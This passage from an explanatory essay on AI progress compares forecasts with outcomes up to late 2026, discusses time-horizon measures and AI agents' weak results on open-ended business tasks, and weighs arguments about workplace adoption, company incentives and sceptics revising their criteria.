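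### How good the forecasts have been

Todd compared forecasts about AI with what happened in the 18 months up to October 2026 and found that almost everyone had underestimated progress. Superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated it the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and developments they expected within six months generally took six to 18. Todd himself forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a test of difficult mathematics, by the end of 2026, but it had reached 94% by September.

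AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades less generously and reaches a different result. It marks prominent predictions as hits or misses, and by August only one of the five it had settled was a hit. The misses included OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's prediction that agents would join the workforce in 2025 and Amodei's that AI would soon write 90% of code.

The two results are compatible because Todd counts a prediction that comes true a few months late as a small error, while the Ledger counts it as a complete miss. The Ledger also covers very few predictions, chosen because they were prominent. Amodei maintains that AI was writing 90% of code on time at Anthropic and some other places, though Anthropic later published a figure of 80% of merged code, which suggests that the answer depends on how one counts.

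If Todd's finding about company leaders also applied to Douglas, a solution predicted within a year would take one to three years and arrive between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028. This is a very rough guide, because Todd's questions were mostly about benchmark scores and revenue, and none of the scored forecasts he describes was about learning during use. Forecasters were also right to expect little effect on employment and GDP so far, so progress hasn't beaten expectations everywhere.

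In July 2026, Wiblin brought his forecast for human-level AI forward by roughly a year, after useful agents had arrived about a year earlier than he expected. He thought fully automated AI research was imaginable in 2027 and plausible in 2028, but he could still see it taking until the mid-2030s. One of his reasons for the later date was that current models may lack some crucial ability that existing methods can't easily train, such as learning from few examples. Another was that nobody outside the AI companies knows how much training on tasks with clear scores improves performance on tasks without them.

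He also points out that time horizons are based on how long tasks take people who are new to the codebase. Someone who already knew the software might need only a tenth of the time for some tasks, so a model with a 20-hour time horizon might be doing what an experienced employee does in two hours. Because the measure compares AI with newcomers, it can rise quickly without showing that agents gain anything from experience.

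On messier work, the results up to July were much less impressive. The AI-managed café in Stockholm went from $18,000 in the bank to $2,000 in two months. In Vending-Bench 2, a simulated vending machine business, the best models' final balance rose over a year from about $1,000 to about $10,000, but its creators think a good human player could make over $60,000. Models were clearly improving at messy work, but nobody could tell whether that progress was catching up with their progress on well-defined tasks.

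### From a working agent to a changed workplace

Kapoor and colleagues expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they think the timing of social change will depend more on how fast people and organisations adapt. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. Their position is compatible with agents that learn on the job in 2027, but it implies that companies might take much longer to reorganise their work around them.

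Patel has called this kind of explanation "cope". Borrowing an argument from Steven Byrnes, he notes that skilled immigrants fit into an economy quickly, and that an AI should do so even more easily because it could read all of a company's messages and files in minutes. He concludes that if companies aren't hiring AI in place of people, it must lack something that people have.

Amodei takes a position between the two. He points out that programmers at large companies can install Claude Code as easily as those at start-ups, yet large companies adopt it many months later because they need approval from lawyers and security staff. Since the model is the same in both places, this is good evidence that organisations slow adoption. But it accounts for a delay of months and can't explain why a café run by AI loses money.

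The two explanations also overlap. An agent that learned a company's habits by itself would need less preparation from the company, so better learning would also speed up adoption. The agent would still need legal approval, which might be harder to get if its behaviour changed every week.

### Interests and moving criteria

Developers have a financial incentive to say the remaining problems are manageable. Anthropic listed its shares in November 2026, as Zvi Mowshowitz noted that day, and investors presumably care what its agents will be able to do. Todd's results suggest that this incentive has made company leaders only a little too optimistic. The incentive matters more when a prediction is vague, because a company can release a new memory feature and declare continual learning solved. Sutskever may have the opposite incentive, since a new company has more to gain if its larger rivals are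 missing something.

The sceptics have changed their criteria. Patel admits doing so in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. In 2020, if he had seen Gemini 3, a Google model from 2025, he would have been certain that it could automate half of knowledge work. It couldn't, so he concluded that such work involves more than he had realised. He expects to change his criteria again in 2030, after companies have made significant progress on continual learning and begun to earn hundreds of billions of dollars.

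Revising a definition is reasonable when a job turns out to involve more than expected, but the revenue is arriving much sooner than Patel predicted. According to Todd, OpenAI and Anthropic reached a combined annualized revenue of $100 billion by July 2026, while their models still had frozen weights. Agents that learn poorly are worth far more than Patel's argument suggested, even if they can't yet replace his editors.

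His two predictions from June 2025 are more useful because he set the criteria in advance. For learning on the job, his example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands the channel, its audience and his preferences as well as a human editor would. A developer could start testing this now with an agent that keeps notes, but would have to use the same model for all six months. Otherwise, nobody could tell whether the editor had improved by learning the job or because the developer had released a better model.
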